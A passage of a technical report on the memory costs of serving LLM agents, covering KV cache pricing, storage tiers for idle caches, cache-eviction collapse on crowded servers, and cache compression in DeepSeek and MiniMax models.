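The new prices also change the cost split that TraceLab found. In the study, a cached token cost about a tenth as much as a new one. It now costs a twentieth as much with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and a fortieth as much with Claude Fable 5.2. If all the tokens in TraceLab were charged at Fable's prices, with no extra charge for writing to the cache, rereading would make up about 29% of the cost, input outside the cache 51% and output 20%. At Gemini 4's prices, rereading would make up about 45%. Rereading therefore made up most of the cost at prices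 from the first half of 2026, but may no longer do so. The growing context still causes most of the expense, because most of the input outside the cache was old history that the server had lost. But more of that expense now comes from cache misses and less from cached reads.

### Prices and the cost of memory

Companies choose their list prices and can change them while the hardware stays the same. The price of Gemini 4 Argon, for example, doubled on December 1, 2026, because a promotion ended. A company may also sell below cost to win customers, or charge more than it needs to because a model has no close rival. Prices therefore show at most what an agent's operator has to pay, and operators can afford a context of several hundred thousand tokens for many kinds of professional work.

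Pricing also doesn't match how a server uses memory. The customer pays for cached tokens once per step, but with full attention the chip reads them once for each token it generates. That is 214 reads in a step with the median output of 214 tokens, and 2,000 reads in a step with 2,000 tokens of output. The price of output has to cover the difference, but Anthropic and Google charge the same for an output token after 1,000 tokens of context as after 900,000. In the eight-H100 example, generating a token cost the operator 16 times as much with 128,000 tokens of context as with 8,000. If something similar is true of current models, customers with short contexts are helping to pay for those with long ones.

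Surcharges are no better as a measure. Nothing in the memory formula changes at 272,000 tokens, where OpenAI's surcharge starts. OpenAI may move longer requests to differently configured machines, or may want to discourage them. Google's single rate for Gemini 4 could mean that the new model stores less per token, that long requests are rare enough for their extra cost to average out, or that Google wants to attract customers with long contexts. The companies publish neither their cache sizes nor their server layouts, so outsiders can't convert a price per token into a price per gigabyte.

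Google lists a storage fee for older models, which is the closest thing to a price for occupied memory. Keeping a million tokens in the cache for an hour costs $4.50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Reading those tokens once with Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.40, so an hour of storage costs about as much as 11 reads. At TraceLab's average of about 28 seconds per step, including tool calls, a busy agent would read its cache about 127 times an hour and pay around $51 for reading, compared with $4.50 for storage. An agent that waits an hour between steps would pay about 11 times as much for storage as for reading.

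## Where is the memory kept while an agent waits, and is there enough hardware?

While an agent waits for a tool or its user, the server can keep the idle cache in HBM, move it to cheaper memory, or discard it and rerun prefill later. Keeping the cache in HBM leaves less space for other sessions, while moving or discarding it delays the agent when it resumes.

### Hold, move or discard

On the server with eight H100s and Llama-3-70B, a session of 128,000 tokens has a 42 GB cache. If the cache stays in HBM while the agent waits, the next step can start at once, but the idle session occupies one of only eleven places in memory.

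The nearest alternative is host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the server's main processors. According to *Idleness is Relative* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a typical server with eight H100s has 1 TB of host memory, enough for at most 24 such caches. Each chip has its own link to host memory and needs only its eighth of the cache. *SAGA* (2026) gives 25 GB per second as a practical speed for one link on servers with the older A100 chip, and H100 links should be faster.

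Solid-state disks hold much more. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes data centres where the eight chips in each server reach shared storage over one link of up to 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second.

If the server has discarded the cache, it must process all 128,000 tokens again. This takes about 40 quadrillion operations, 55% of them for attention and the rest for multiplications by the weights. Eight H100s at full speed perform 7.9 quadrillion operations per second, so they would need about five seconds.

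| Where the cache waits | Speed | Delay before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | – | none |
| Host memory | 8 × 25 GB/s | 0.21 seconds |
| Shared storage | 50 GB/s | 0.84 seconds |
| Discarded | 7.9 quadrillion operations/s | 5 seconds |

These are all best cases, because other sessions use the same links and chips. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, measured a similar gap on a smaller scale, using an 8-billion-parameter model on an AMD MI300X with 21,600 tokens of context. Prefill took about 0.15 seconds when the cache was still in HBM and 2 seconds when it was gone.

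Reloading a saved KV cache becomes more favorable relative to recomputing it as the context grows, because prefill includes work that grows with the square of the context length and reloading does not. Recomputing can still be better on a slow network. In *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), recomputing looked preferable for five of eight contexts over a 10-gigabit link, but reloading was better in every test at 25 gigabits and above.

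Moving a cache also makes little sense if the agent will need it again almost immediately. *SAGA* calculates that moving a 32,000-token cache for Llama-3-70B over one link takes 0.43 seconds each way, or 0.86 seconds for the round trip. The median file operation in the paper took 0.045 seconds, and the median code execution took 0.18 seconds. The server can avoid some of the outward delay by copying the cache in advance. Wu and colleagues write each block of tokens (64, for example) to disk as soon as it is complete.

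### How long to keep an idle cache

Most pauses are short, but a few are very long. In TraceLab, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds, and the 4% of calls that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. The median wait for a user was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten exceeded 20 minutes. The length of a pause is unknown at its start, so a server needs a limit on how long it keeps the cache.

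Zhu and colleagues used the recorded pauses to calculate the effect of different retention times. They assumed that the server reuses the whole context if the pause is shorter than the retention time, and none of it otherwise.

| Retention time | Ideal cache hit rate | Size of idle caches relative to active ones | Prefill relative to the necessary amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 | 18.9 |
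| 5 minutes | about 94% | about 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 | 1.8 |

Using 2.7 times the storage adds only the last few points of hit rate, but this cuts the tokens that miss the cache from about 6% to 1.4%, so the server has only about a quarter as much prefill to do. Keeping everything in HBM for an hour would still be very wasteful, because fewer than two of the eleven sessions that fit on the eight H100s would be active at any time, compared with about six at a retention time of one minute.

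The real servers behind TraceLab processed 5.3 times as many tokens as necessary, with ratios of 8.1 for Claude Code and 3.9 for Codex. Cache misses began to appear after pauses of about five minutes, and after an hour almost nothing remained in the cache. New text made up less than 3% of what the servers had to process after a user's message. If the cache had always survived users' pauses, the total bill would have been at most 12.8% lower.

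An agent program can also keep its cache from expiring by sending a small request every few minutes, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. At the prices they used for Claude Opus, writing a token to the cache again cost 12.5 times as much as reading it, so refreshing the cache every five minutes would save the customer money during pauses of up to about an hour. However, the server has to store the idle cache for longer.

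In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) analysed 691,000 sessions from eight days of Deep Research, a Microsoft 365 agent that makes long chains of model and search calls. They estimate that keeping the caches of all live sessions, each at its largest size, would take 502 TB of memory at the busiest moment. The models would be working on those sessions for only 5.6% of the time their caches were in memory. Discarding caches after an idle hour would reduce the peak to 141 TB and raise the share of calls that had to recompute their context only from 4.07% to 4.53%.

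The models were confidential, so these estimates assume as many bytes per token as in Llama-3-70B.

More memory doesn't help when an agent's next call goes to a different deployment, a separate copy of the model that serves part of the traffic. Deep Research sessions used an average of 4.5 deployments. The server reused an average of 89% of the context when consecutive calls went to the same deployment, but only 29% when the next call went to another deployment in the same region. Arya and colleagues calculate that 20.2% of calls would have to recompute their context even with unlimited memory if each deployment could use only its own caches, compared with 5.4% if deployments shared them.

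### How a crowded server collapses

Losing a few caches would merely slow a server down if the damage stopped there. Three studies from late 2026 independently found that it can instead feed on itself:

1. A burst of new sessions arrives, and their caches no longer fit in memory together with the existing ones.
2. The server evicts the caches it has used least recently, which often belong to agents waiting for a tool.
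3. When those agents return, the server has to process their whole contexts again.
4. The extra prefill delays every session. Sessions therefore take longer to finish, while new ones keep arriving at the usual rate.
5. With more sessions competing for the same memory, the server evicts caches even sooner, until almost every step misses the cache.

The collapse may last long after the burst ends. Valse and Jannesari (2026) tested this in *Inside the Trap* on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, with one A100 or H200 chip. Their artificial sessions averaged about 15 steps, with 5 seconds of tool time between steps. A cache hit left 551 tokens to process, and a miss left about 11,100.

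The researchers chose arrival rates that the server could handle easily with a working cache but not without one, then added 200 sessions within a minute. In all 30 runs, the server was still getting no cache hits when the test ended about two hours later. The 30 matching runs without the burst stayed healthy. In one setup, bursts of 25 and 40 sessions did no lasting damage, a burst of 50 caused a collapse in one of three runs, and bursts of 60 and 100 always caused one. One further run collapsed without a burst, after every tool call took 30 seconds longer for 15 minutes.

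Whether a collapsed server can recover by itself depends on how much work each session brings when every step misses:

**the backlog shrinks only if arrivals per second × server seconds per uncached session < 1**

In Huang and Liu's setup, a session took about 78 seconds of server time without caching, so an uncached server could catch up only if sessions arrived more than 78 seconds apart. With a working cache, it could handle one every 20 seconds. Sessions normally arrived every 29 seconds, but in one run of each pair, Huang and Liu raised the arrival rate to two and a half times that for five minutes. In 9 of 12 pairs, the cache hit rate fell from 95% to about 11% and stayed there in the run with the burst, but did not collapse in the run without it. In two other pairs, it collapsed in both runs, so ordinary fluctuations in traffic can be enough to cause a collapse.

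In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more realistic traffic from recorded agent sessions on command-line tasks, and ran prefill and decode on separate H100s. Doubling the arrival rate for ten minutes reduced goodput, a measure of useful output, by 88% over the next hour. The median wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60. The server still completed 80% as many model calls as it did without the surge. A 33% surge in arrivals caused no lasting harm.

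The usual warning signs were absent too, since the server had been using only a twelfth of its prefill capacity before the surge. In Lau and colleagues' benchmark, extra load usually left throughput about the same. But the benchmark would probably miss this kind of collapse because it fixed the number of simultaneous sessions, so delays could not make them pile up.

None of the three studies observed a collapse in a commercial service. Valse and Jannesari used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Huang and Liu did not let traffic move to other machines, though a large operator might. But TraceLab's contexts are several times longer than those in the tests, so each cache miss requires more recomputation. In two production traces that Lu and colleagues examined, the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16% to 49%. Their simulations suggest that surges of this size are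 dangerous mainly when a server is already near its limit.

### Letting fewer sessions run

The most reliable fix in these tests was to limit the number of active sessions to what the server's memory can hold and make the rest wait. The active sessions then hit the cache and finish quickly, which makes room for the others. When this cap was in place from the start, none of Valse and Jannesari's 30 runs with the large burst collapsed. When it was applied after a collapse, all nine servers recovered without turning any session away, although each paused session waited six to nine minutes.

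In Huang and Liu's tests, limiting new arrivals alone rescued only two of eight collapsed servers, because the sessions already on the server kept evicting each other's caches. When they also paused existing sessions between steps, all seven servers on which they tried it recovered within six minutes.

Their best method counts tokens instead of sessions, since one long session may need as much memory as ten short ones. It admits sessions while their combined contexts fill no more than 75% of the cache memory and pauses some when they exceed 95%. It also restored the cache in a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, but the queue kept growing because sessions arrived slightly faster than even a healthy server could complete them.

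Extra host memory delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With room for about 900,000 more tokens, four of six servers still failed after a burst, though they failed 40 to 60 minutes into the run instead of 20 to 25. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, adding host memory with 40 times the capacity of the HBM cache roughly doubled the load from which a server could recover, from 9 to 19.5 sessions per minute. Beyond that, decoding became the limit.

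### Choosing which cache to give up

Even without a burst, a server can do better than evict the least recently used cache. CacheWise, designed by Tiwari and colleagues, uses the name and arguments of the tool an agent has called to predict when the agent will return. A file search usually finishes quickly, while a test suite may take minutes. CacheWise evicts the cache it predicts will be needed last and gives priority to steps whose caches are still in HBM.

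On two H200s with a 32-billion-parameter model, the method reduced evictions by a factor of 2 to 2.6 and made sessions up to 3.5 times faster. It made little difference with ten sessions or fewer, because there was already enough memory. It also made the slowest 1% of model calls slower, since new sessions had to wait. When the server moved evicted caches to host memory instead of discarding them, the method made sessions only 1.19 times faster. Most of its benefit therefore came from avoiding repeated prefill, which a server can also do by adding host memory.

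Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuum*, argue that a fast reload does not solve the whole problem. While an agent waits for its tool, other sessions take its place in HBM, and it must queue for space when it returns. Continuum holds the cache in HBM for a time τ, chosen to maximise:

**P(τ) × (η × average queueing delay + time to reload or recompute) − τ**

P(τ) is the share of past calls to the same tool that finished within τ seconds. The factor η is 1 if all sessions have the same number of steps and 0 if the number of steps already taken doesn't help predict how many remain. Suppose η is 1, queueing takes 2 seconds and reloading takes 1 second. Suppose also that 80% of calls finish within half a second and 90% within 10 seconds. Holding the cache for half a second is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.9 seconds. Holding it for 10 seconds is worth 0.9 × 3 − 10 = −7.3 seconds, so the server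 should release the cache early.

In replays of coding and web-search sessions, Continuum cut delays by a factor of 1.12 to 3.66. It relies on how long the same tool took in the past, which can be a poor guide. Xia and colleagues instead rank sessions by the share of recent time spent waiting for tools. The sessions that waited least stay in HBM, the next go to host memory, and the server discards the rest if necessary. Under high load, this gave 64% more throughput on average than the best alternative they tested. In their traces, a short pause followed another short pause at least 75% of the time, so recent behaviour is a fairly good predictor.

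### The supply of memory

HBM per chip grew from 80 GB on the H100 to 141 GB on the H200, 192 GB on the B200 and 288 GB on Blackwell Ultra, but growth nearly stopped with the latest generation, Vera Rubin. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, puts the increase from Blackwell Ultra at roughly 3%. A technical post from the same day (NVIDIA, 2026) lists 288 GB for both.

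Memory bandwidth did improve, from 8 terabytes per second on the B200 to 19.2 on Rubin. A Rubin chip can therefore read its full memory in 15 milliseconds instead of 24, which raises the maximum speed when memory is full from 42 to about 67 tokens per second for each session.

Alongside the 3%, Elmeleegy reports Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times as much agent throughput per dollar as Blackwell Ultra on SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark. The technical post also reports a factor of up to 30, but per megawatt and at 160 tokens per second for each user.

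That speed probably explains part of the gain. If each decode step produces one token, 160 tokens per second leaves 6.25 milliseconds per step. A chip with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth can read 50 GB in that time, and a Rubin chip can read 120 GB. If the weights on each chip take up 40 GB, the older chip can also read 10 GB of caches and the newer one 80 GB, eight times as much. At lower speeds the advantage should be smaller. Nvidia's comparison therefore shows that a system can serve far more active agents with the same HBM capacity, but it is less informative about where to keep the caches of idle ones.

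Nvidia recommends keeping idle caches in a series of cheaper tiers of memory and storage. The Vera processor has up to 1.5 TB of ordinary memory and a link of 1.8 terabytes per second to the Rubin chips, according to the technical post. At that speed, the 42 GB cache would take 23 milliseconds to reload, or 47 if the figure counts both directions together. The next tier down is CMX, a storage system that many servers share. Elmeleegy says that CMX omits the long-term data protection of ordinary company storage, which a temporary cache doesn't need, and that it costs far less per bit than HBM, though the post gives no prices.

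Storage links may then become the bottleneck. In the coding sessions that Wu and colleagues recorded at DeepSeek, each step added an average of 429 tokens to a context of 32,700, so the chips had little to compute but a large cache to load, even though DeepSeek's models store unusually little per token. From Nvidia's Ampere generation to Blackwell, data-transfer capacity relative to computing speed fell by a factor of 14.4. DualPath uses otherwise idle storage links on the decode servers, which almost doubled throughput in Wu and colleagues' tests.

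Memory supply is also tightening and prices are rising, according to Elmeleegy, who wrote in November 2026 that Nvidia expected this to continue in the near term. Nvidia is a major buyer of HBM, so it is probably well informed, but it also has an interest in persuading customers that they need its complete systems instead of more memory per chip. Using host memory would only partly avoid a shortage, because host memory and HBM are both made from DRAM chips, and the same few companies make most of both. Solid-state disks use a different type of chip.

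Storing the 141 TB of caches in the Microsoft estimate would take all the HBM of about 490 Rubin chips, or the ordinary memory of 94 Vera processors. That is a lot of equipment for one service, but a large company could easily obtain it, and a model with smaller caches would need less. The supply of hardware therefore makes it expensive to keep every idle agent's cache in HBM, but it doesn't prevent a company from running many agents that spend most of their time waiting.

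### Phones and laptops

A phone serves only one user, but it has far less memory and bandwidth than a server. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that operates phone apps on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end phone processor. The agent used Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid model in which 24 of the 32 layers have a fixed-size state and the other eight use full attention. The fixed-size state takes up about 53 MB, and the full-attention cache grows by about 33 KB per token.

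At 128,000 tokens, the growing part would need 4.2 GB. If all 32 layers used full attention of the same kind, it would need 16.8 GB, more memory than most phones have in total. The agent never gets near this length, because the app rebuilds the prompt at each step from the current screen and the last three actions. Its text prompts average 648 tokens.

Even so, the phone has to read 2.9 GB of weights for every token. In one test this took 62 milliseconds, which implies a read speed of about 47 GB per second, a seventieth of an H100's. At the measured rate of 1.3 milliseconds per token, prefill for 100,000 tokens would take more than two minutes, even without counting the extra time attention takes as the input grows. A phone that discards a long cache therefore needs much longer than a server to rebuild it.

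Keeping the model loaded while the agent waits drains the phone's battery faster. With the screen off, the phone drew 0.25 watts without the model and 0.76 watts with it loaded. Five minutes of waiting with the model loaded used as much energy as 12 to 15 agent steps, but if the model was unloaded, the next start took 9 seconds. Chen and colleagues reduced the standby power to 0.22 watts by letting the processor sleep with the model still in memory.

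Laptops have more room. Suppose one has 32 GB of memory, of which other programs use 8 GB and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights uses 5 GB. The remaining 19 GB could hold about 145,000 tokens of cache. If the memory delivers 120 GB per second, the model would generate at most 24 tokens per second at the start of a session and 5 with a full cache, so a long session would become unpleasantly slow before it ran out of space.

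## How small can the memory per token be made?

Most of the calculations so far have used Llama-3-70B, which stores 327,680 bytes per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, stores 890 bytes per token in its main cache, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). That is 368 times less, even though the model has far more parameters and accepts up to a million tokens. DeepSeek combined several methods to achieve this, each of which reduces a different factor in the size formula.

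### Six ways to store less

| Method | Factor it reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Key-value heads | 8 instead of 64 in Llama 2 70B |
| Multi-head latent attention | Numbers per token in each layer | One short vector for all heads in DeepSeek-V3 |
| Sliding windows | Layers that store the whole history | Some layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss models |
| Merging tokens | Entries per token | One entry for 4 or 128 tokens in DeepSeek-V4 |
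| Sharing across layers | Layers that store their own cache | 4 of 38 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Low precision | Bytes per number | About 0.56 instead of 2 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |

In the original transformer design, every head stores its own keys and values. Llama 1 65B, from early 2023, has 64 heads in each of 80 layers and needs 2.6 MB per token, according to a calculation in three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026). Grouped-query attention, which Llama-3-70B uses, divides this by eight.

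Multi-head latent attention compresses each token's vector into one short vector per layer and stores only that. Each head has its own learned matrices for turning the short vector into keys and values, so the heads can still extract different information from the same stored vector.

A layer with a sliding window of 128 tokens attends only to the last 128 tokens and can discard everything older. If 60 of Llama-3-70B's 80 layers worked this way, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 328 GB to 82 GB. The other 20 layers would have to supply nearly all the older information. In theory, information from older tokens can also pass through a stack of sliding-window layers, moving up to one window further at each layer, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites earlier work in which it travelled a much shorter distance.

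Memory per token is a product of several factors, so savings on different factors multiply. Lowering the precision is the simplest of the six methods, since it only rounds the stored numbers more coarsely and doesn't change the model's structure.

### Merging and selecting tokens in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 came out earlier in 2026 in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. About half of its layers use a method called Compressed Sparse Attention, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes in detail. Such a layer works as follows:

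1. It computes an entry of 512 numbers for each token, along with learned weights for how much each token should contribute. It then merges four tokens into one entry, a weighted sum that also draws on the four tokens before them. The merged entry serves as both key and value, so the factor of 2 in the size formula disappears too.
2. It makes a shorter index key of 128 numbers for each merged entry.
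3. For each new token, it computes 64 short index queries and compares them with every index key. The score of a merged entry is Σ wₕ · max(0, qₕ·k), where k is the index key, qₕ is one of the 64 queries and wₕ is that query's weight.
4. It attends only to the entries with the highest scores, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash, plus the last 128 tokens in unmerged form.

A token can attend only to complete earlier groups, so without the unmerged window it would miss some of the text just before it. With a million tokens of context, a V4-Pro layer of this kind has 250,000 merged entries and reads about 0.4% of them.

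Most of the remaining layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens then take up only about 7,800 entries, few enough for each layer to read all of them.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per generated token as DeepSeek-V3.2, its 2025 predecessor, and 10% as much cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. V4-Pro uses more parameters per token than V3.2, so its attention computation alone must be less than 27% of V3.2's. The V4 models need about 2% of the cache that a common form of grouped-query attention, with eight key-value heads and 16-bit numbers, would need.

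Merging four tokens into one entry could blur details that an agent needs later, such as an exact file name. In DeepSeek's tests with a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on MRCR, which measures how well a model finds particular items in its context. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9. The three models ranked in the same order on CorpusQA, which is closer to real use. V4's retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined visibly. Google and Anthropic have not published how their models store context, so it is unclear whether compression explains the gap to Claude, but nothing in these results suggests that compression made long contexts unusable.

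### Sharing one cache among many layers

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens than V4 and gets most of its savings from sharing between layers. It has 40 layers. The first two have only a sliding window, and the other 38 also use the long history:

- Layers 3 to 20 form three groups of six. The first layer of each group makes and stores merged entries, one for every two tokens, and selects the best 512 for the current token. The other five layers in the group use the same entries and the same selection.
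- Layers 21 to 40 all share a single set of entries, one per token. Every fourth layer makes a new selection from this set, and the three layers after it use that selection.

The 38 layers therefore store only four sets of entries. Each layer still computes its own queries and keeps its own window of recent tokens, so layers that share entries can use them differently.

The shared set for the upper half of the model comes from the output of layer 20, so prefill can stop halfway for nearly all input tokens, which nearly halves the computation. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, which suits agents because their inputs are much longer than their outputs.

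DeepSeek also stores the entries as 4-bit numbers. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each group of 16 numbers is multiplied by a shared 8-bit scale. DeepSeek applied the same rounding during the last stage of training so the model could adapt, and reports only a marginal loss of quality.

The 890 bytes follow from these settings. An entry of 512 numbers takes 256 bytes plus 32 for the scales, or 288 in total, and its index key takes 68. The lower half of the model stores three sets with one entry for every two tokens, and the upper half stores one set with one entry per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token:

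**2.5 × (288 + 68) bytes = 890 bytes per token**

If each of the 38 layers stored its own entries, the cache would hold 29 entries, or about 10,300 bytes, per token. Sharing entries between layers reduces the cache almost twelvefold.

The shared selections also save computation. In the upper half, only the first layer searches the whole history. It passes on up to 16,384 candidates, and later selections are made from those. DeepSeek calculates that lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation for each generated token by only a quarter.

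That calculation counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. The index search, the part that grows with the context, uses 4-bit numbers, so the weighting makes the growth look smaller. At a million tokens, the search takes about 20 billion operations per token, compared with about 32 billion for the multiplications by the weights. If all operations counted equally, the increase would be more than half, which is still very little for a context 256 times as long.

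### What the 890 bytes leave out

The figure excludes the sliding windows, which LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) describes as 8-bit caches of the last 128 positions in every layer. At 512 bytes per position, the 40 windows take up about 2.6 MB per session. This is more than the main cache in sessions shorter than about 3,000 tokens, but it never grows, so it is negligible in long sessions.

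The 890 MB figure also omits the model's weights, which need far more memory. three.dev points out that a cache of that size would fit on almost any graphics chip of the past decade, but the model's 552 billion main parameters would take up 276 GB even at 4 bits each. Another 196 billion parameters are in lookup tables, which the server can keep in host memory.

The windows are small but awkward to keep for an idle agent. In V4, copies of them took up nearly half of the space DeepSeek used for stored caches, even though a server normally needs a window again only within minutes. If the server has discarded the windows, rebuilding them exactly takes a lot of computation, because a window entry in one layer depends on 128 tokens in the layer below, each of which depends on 128 tokens in the layer below that, and so on. For 20 layers, the server would have to reprocess 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens.

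With V4.1-Flash, the server reprocesses only the last 128 tokens, which leaves the recomputed values slightly inaccurate. DeepSeek calls this method bounded replay. It lets DeepSeek keep the windows in host memory for a few minutes and leave them out of long-term storage. Because the main cache is also a quarter of its former size, the total stored cache is about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's.

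DeepSeek keeps this stored cache for at least 72 hours, whereas the servers behind TraceLab had discarded almost everything after an hour. Because 72 hours covers nights and most weekends, far fewer returning users would have to wait for their old text to go through prefill again.

With bounded replay, the keys and values of new text depend slightly on where the replay began, so the same conversation can produce slightly different caches. DeepSeek found that this had a negligible effect on answer quality, but warns that the approximation, or selecting the wrong entries, could still cause failures in situations it hasn't tested.

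### Results on agent and long-context tests

DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with its own V4-Pro and with two strong closed models of the time. The scores are percentages:

| Test | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 62.7 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 90.6 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 54.8 | 43.2 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
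| ProgramBench (rebuilding whole programs) | 20.3 | 15.5 | 37.0 | 23.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (expert-level tasks) | 31.2 | 12.4 | 51.8 | 39.9 |

V4.1-Flash does well on ordinary agent work but clearly trails on the hardest tasks. DeepSeek attributes the gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to expert knowledge, which depends more on a model's size and training than on its cache. V4.1-Flash also beats V4-Pro on all five tests with less than a fifth of the cache per token, but it had better training data too. The comparison shows that other improvements can outweigh any harm from compression, not that compression is harmless.

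The narrow leads over Claude and GPT are weak evidence of greater capability. On DeepSWE, V4.1-Flash scored from 65.5 to 74.2 depending on which agent program ran it, and the table shows the best of eight scores. Franzen (2026), in a VentureBeat article on the launch, writes that early outside evidence supports the claim of better performance for the price, but not of a clear lead in intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

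There is less evidence on long contexts. On LongBench-V2, a test of questions about long texts, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 before post-training, compared with 51.5 for V4-Pro and 44.7 for V4-Flash. V4-Pro has about three times as many parameters as V4.1-Flash, so its six-point lead may not be due to the difference in cache size. V4-Flash, with half as many parameters as V4.1-Flash and four times the cache per token, scored about the same. DeepSeek's main results for V4.1-Flash don't include MRCR or CorpusQA, the two tests it ran on V4 with a million tokens. Those tests would be the most direct check on whether the smaller cache loses anything.

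DeepSeek (2026) announced at the launch that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from September 14 until a larger V4.1 model was ready. This suggests the company was confident in V4.1-Flash, though lower serving costs gave it a reason to switch regardless.

### Reading less without storing less

Compressed Sparse Attention merges tokens, which makes the cache smaller, and selects entries, so the chip reads less of the cache. Some models only select entries. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, read only part of its cache for each new token, but Together AI points out that the server still had to keep all of it in memory.

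MiniMax M3 also belongs in this group. It adds an index to ordinary grouped-query attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer divides the history into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, the index scores all earlier tokens, and each block takes the score of its highest-scoring token. Each group of query heads then attends to its own choice of 16 blocks, always including the current one, so it reads at most 2,048 tokens however long the context is.

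Lai and colleagues measured the effect on a test model with 109 billion parameters, not on M3. At a million tokens, attention needed 28.4 times less computation than full attention with the same heads. On Nvidia H800 chips, prefill was 14.2 times as fast and decode 7.6 times as fast. These gains are much smaller than the ratio of a million tokens to 2,048, which is almost 500. The index still compares each new token with every earlier one, which accounts for most of the remaining attention computation at that length. Choosing blocks and reading from scattered places in memory also take time.

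The selection did little harm to quality in tests by Lai and colleagues. A model they converted from full attention scored 72.1 on RULER and 45.9 on HELMET, two long-context tests, compared with 72.0 and 46.5 for the full-attention version. These tests went up to 128,000 tokens, but the largest speedups are for a million.

M3 itself is fast in practice. On SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark, vLLM (2026) served it at up to 376 tokens per second.

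Sparse attention of this kind makes the cache slightly larger, because it stores index keys in addition to the usual keys and values. Without the index keys, the test model stores about 84 KB per token, or 84 GB for a million tokens, given its 41 layers, four key-value heads and 16-bit numbers. A server would run out of memory at about the same point as with full attention, although each session would be faster until then.

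Sparse reading can still free HBM indirectly. *HiSparse* (2026) describes a system that keeps the complete cache in cheaper memory outside the chip's HBM and only a limited working set inside it. When a layer selects an entry that is missing from HBM, the system fetches it before attention runs, so the model's output stays the same. The selections for successive tokens overlap, so few fetches are needed. With full attention, the same method would be far too slow because the chip would need the entire cache for every token.

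### Memory for a million tokens

The table converts all figures to decimal units. It counts only the part of the cache that grows with the context.

| Model | Year | Memory for a million tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 2023 | 2.62 TB | Size formula, with dimensions from three.dev |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 328 GB | three.dev |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 70 GB | three.dev |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 48 GB | three.dev |
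| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | about 5 GB | 10% of V3.2, from *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 3.5 GB | three.dev |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 0.89 GB | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

The older models could not accept a million tokens, so their figures are extrapolations. The figures from three.dev, a software company's blog, are secondhand, but DeepSeek's own reports support some of them. By those reports, V4-Flash should need 7% of V3.2's cache, which gives 3.4 GB, and about four times V4.1-Flash's, which gives 3.6 GB. DeepSeek also says its first model, DeepSeek-V1, had a cache 437 times as large as V4.1-Flash's. That implies about 389 GB for a million tokens, close to Llama 2's figure.

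The cache has shrunk about 2,900-fold since Llama 1. The 150,000-fold reduction in three.dev's title is misleading as a measure of the cache because it starts from 130 TB, most of which was a temporary table of attention scores that older programs held in memory during prefill.

### What a smaller constant changes

The cache of V4.1-Flash still grows linearly, but with so few bytes per token, the limits come much later.

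A single million-token session with Llama-3-70B filled the server with eight H100s. If the main weights of V4.1-Flash took up 276 GB, the remaining 364 GB would hold about 400 such sessions. Each session would read only about 180 MB of cache per generated token, mostly index keys. A decode step for all 400 would read about 350 GB in 13 milliseconds, so each session could generate at most about 77 tokens per second. Real speeds would be lower, partly because the chips must exchange a lot of data in a mixture-of-experts model, but memory would no longer limit the server to one session.

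A smaller cache per token also greatly reduces the memory needed to keep idle agents. The estimate of 141 TB for Microsoft's Deep Research agent assumed Llama-3-70B's cache size. At 890 bytes per token, the same sessions would need about 380 GB, which would fit in the HBM of two Rubin chips instead of 490. Reloading a session of 128,000 tokens over a 50 GB/s storage link would take about 2 milliseconds instead of 0.84 seconds, so there would be little reason to keep idle caches in HBM.

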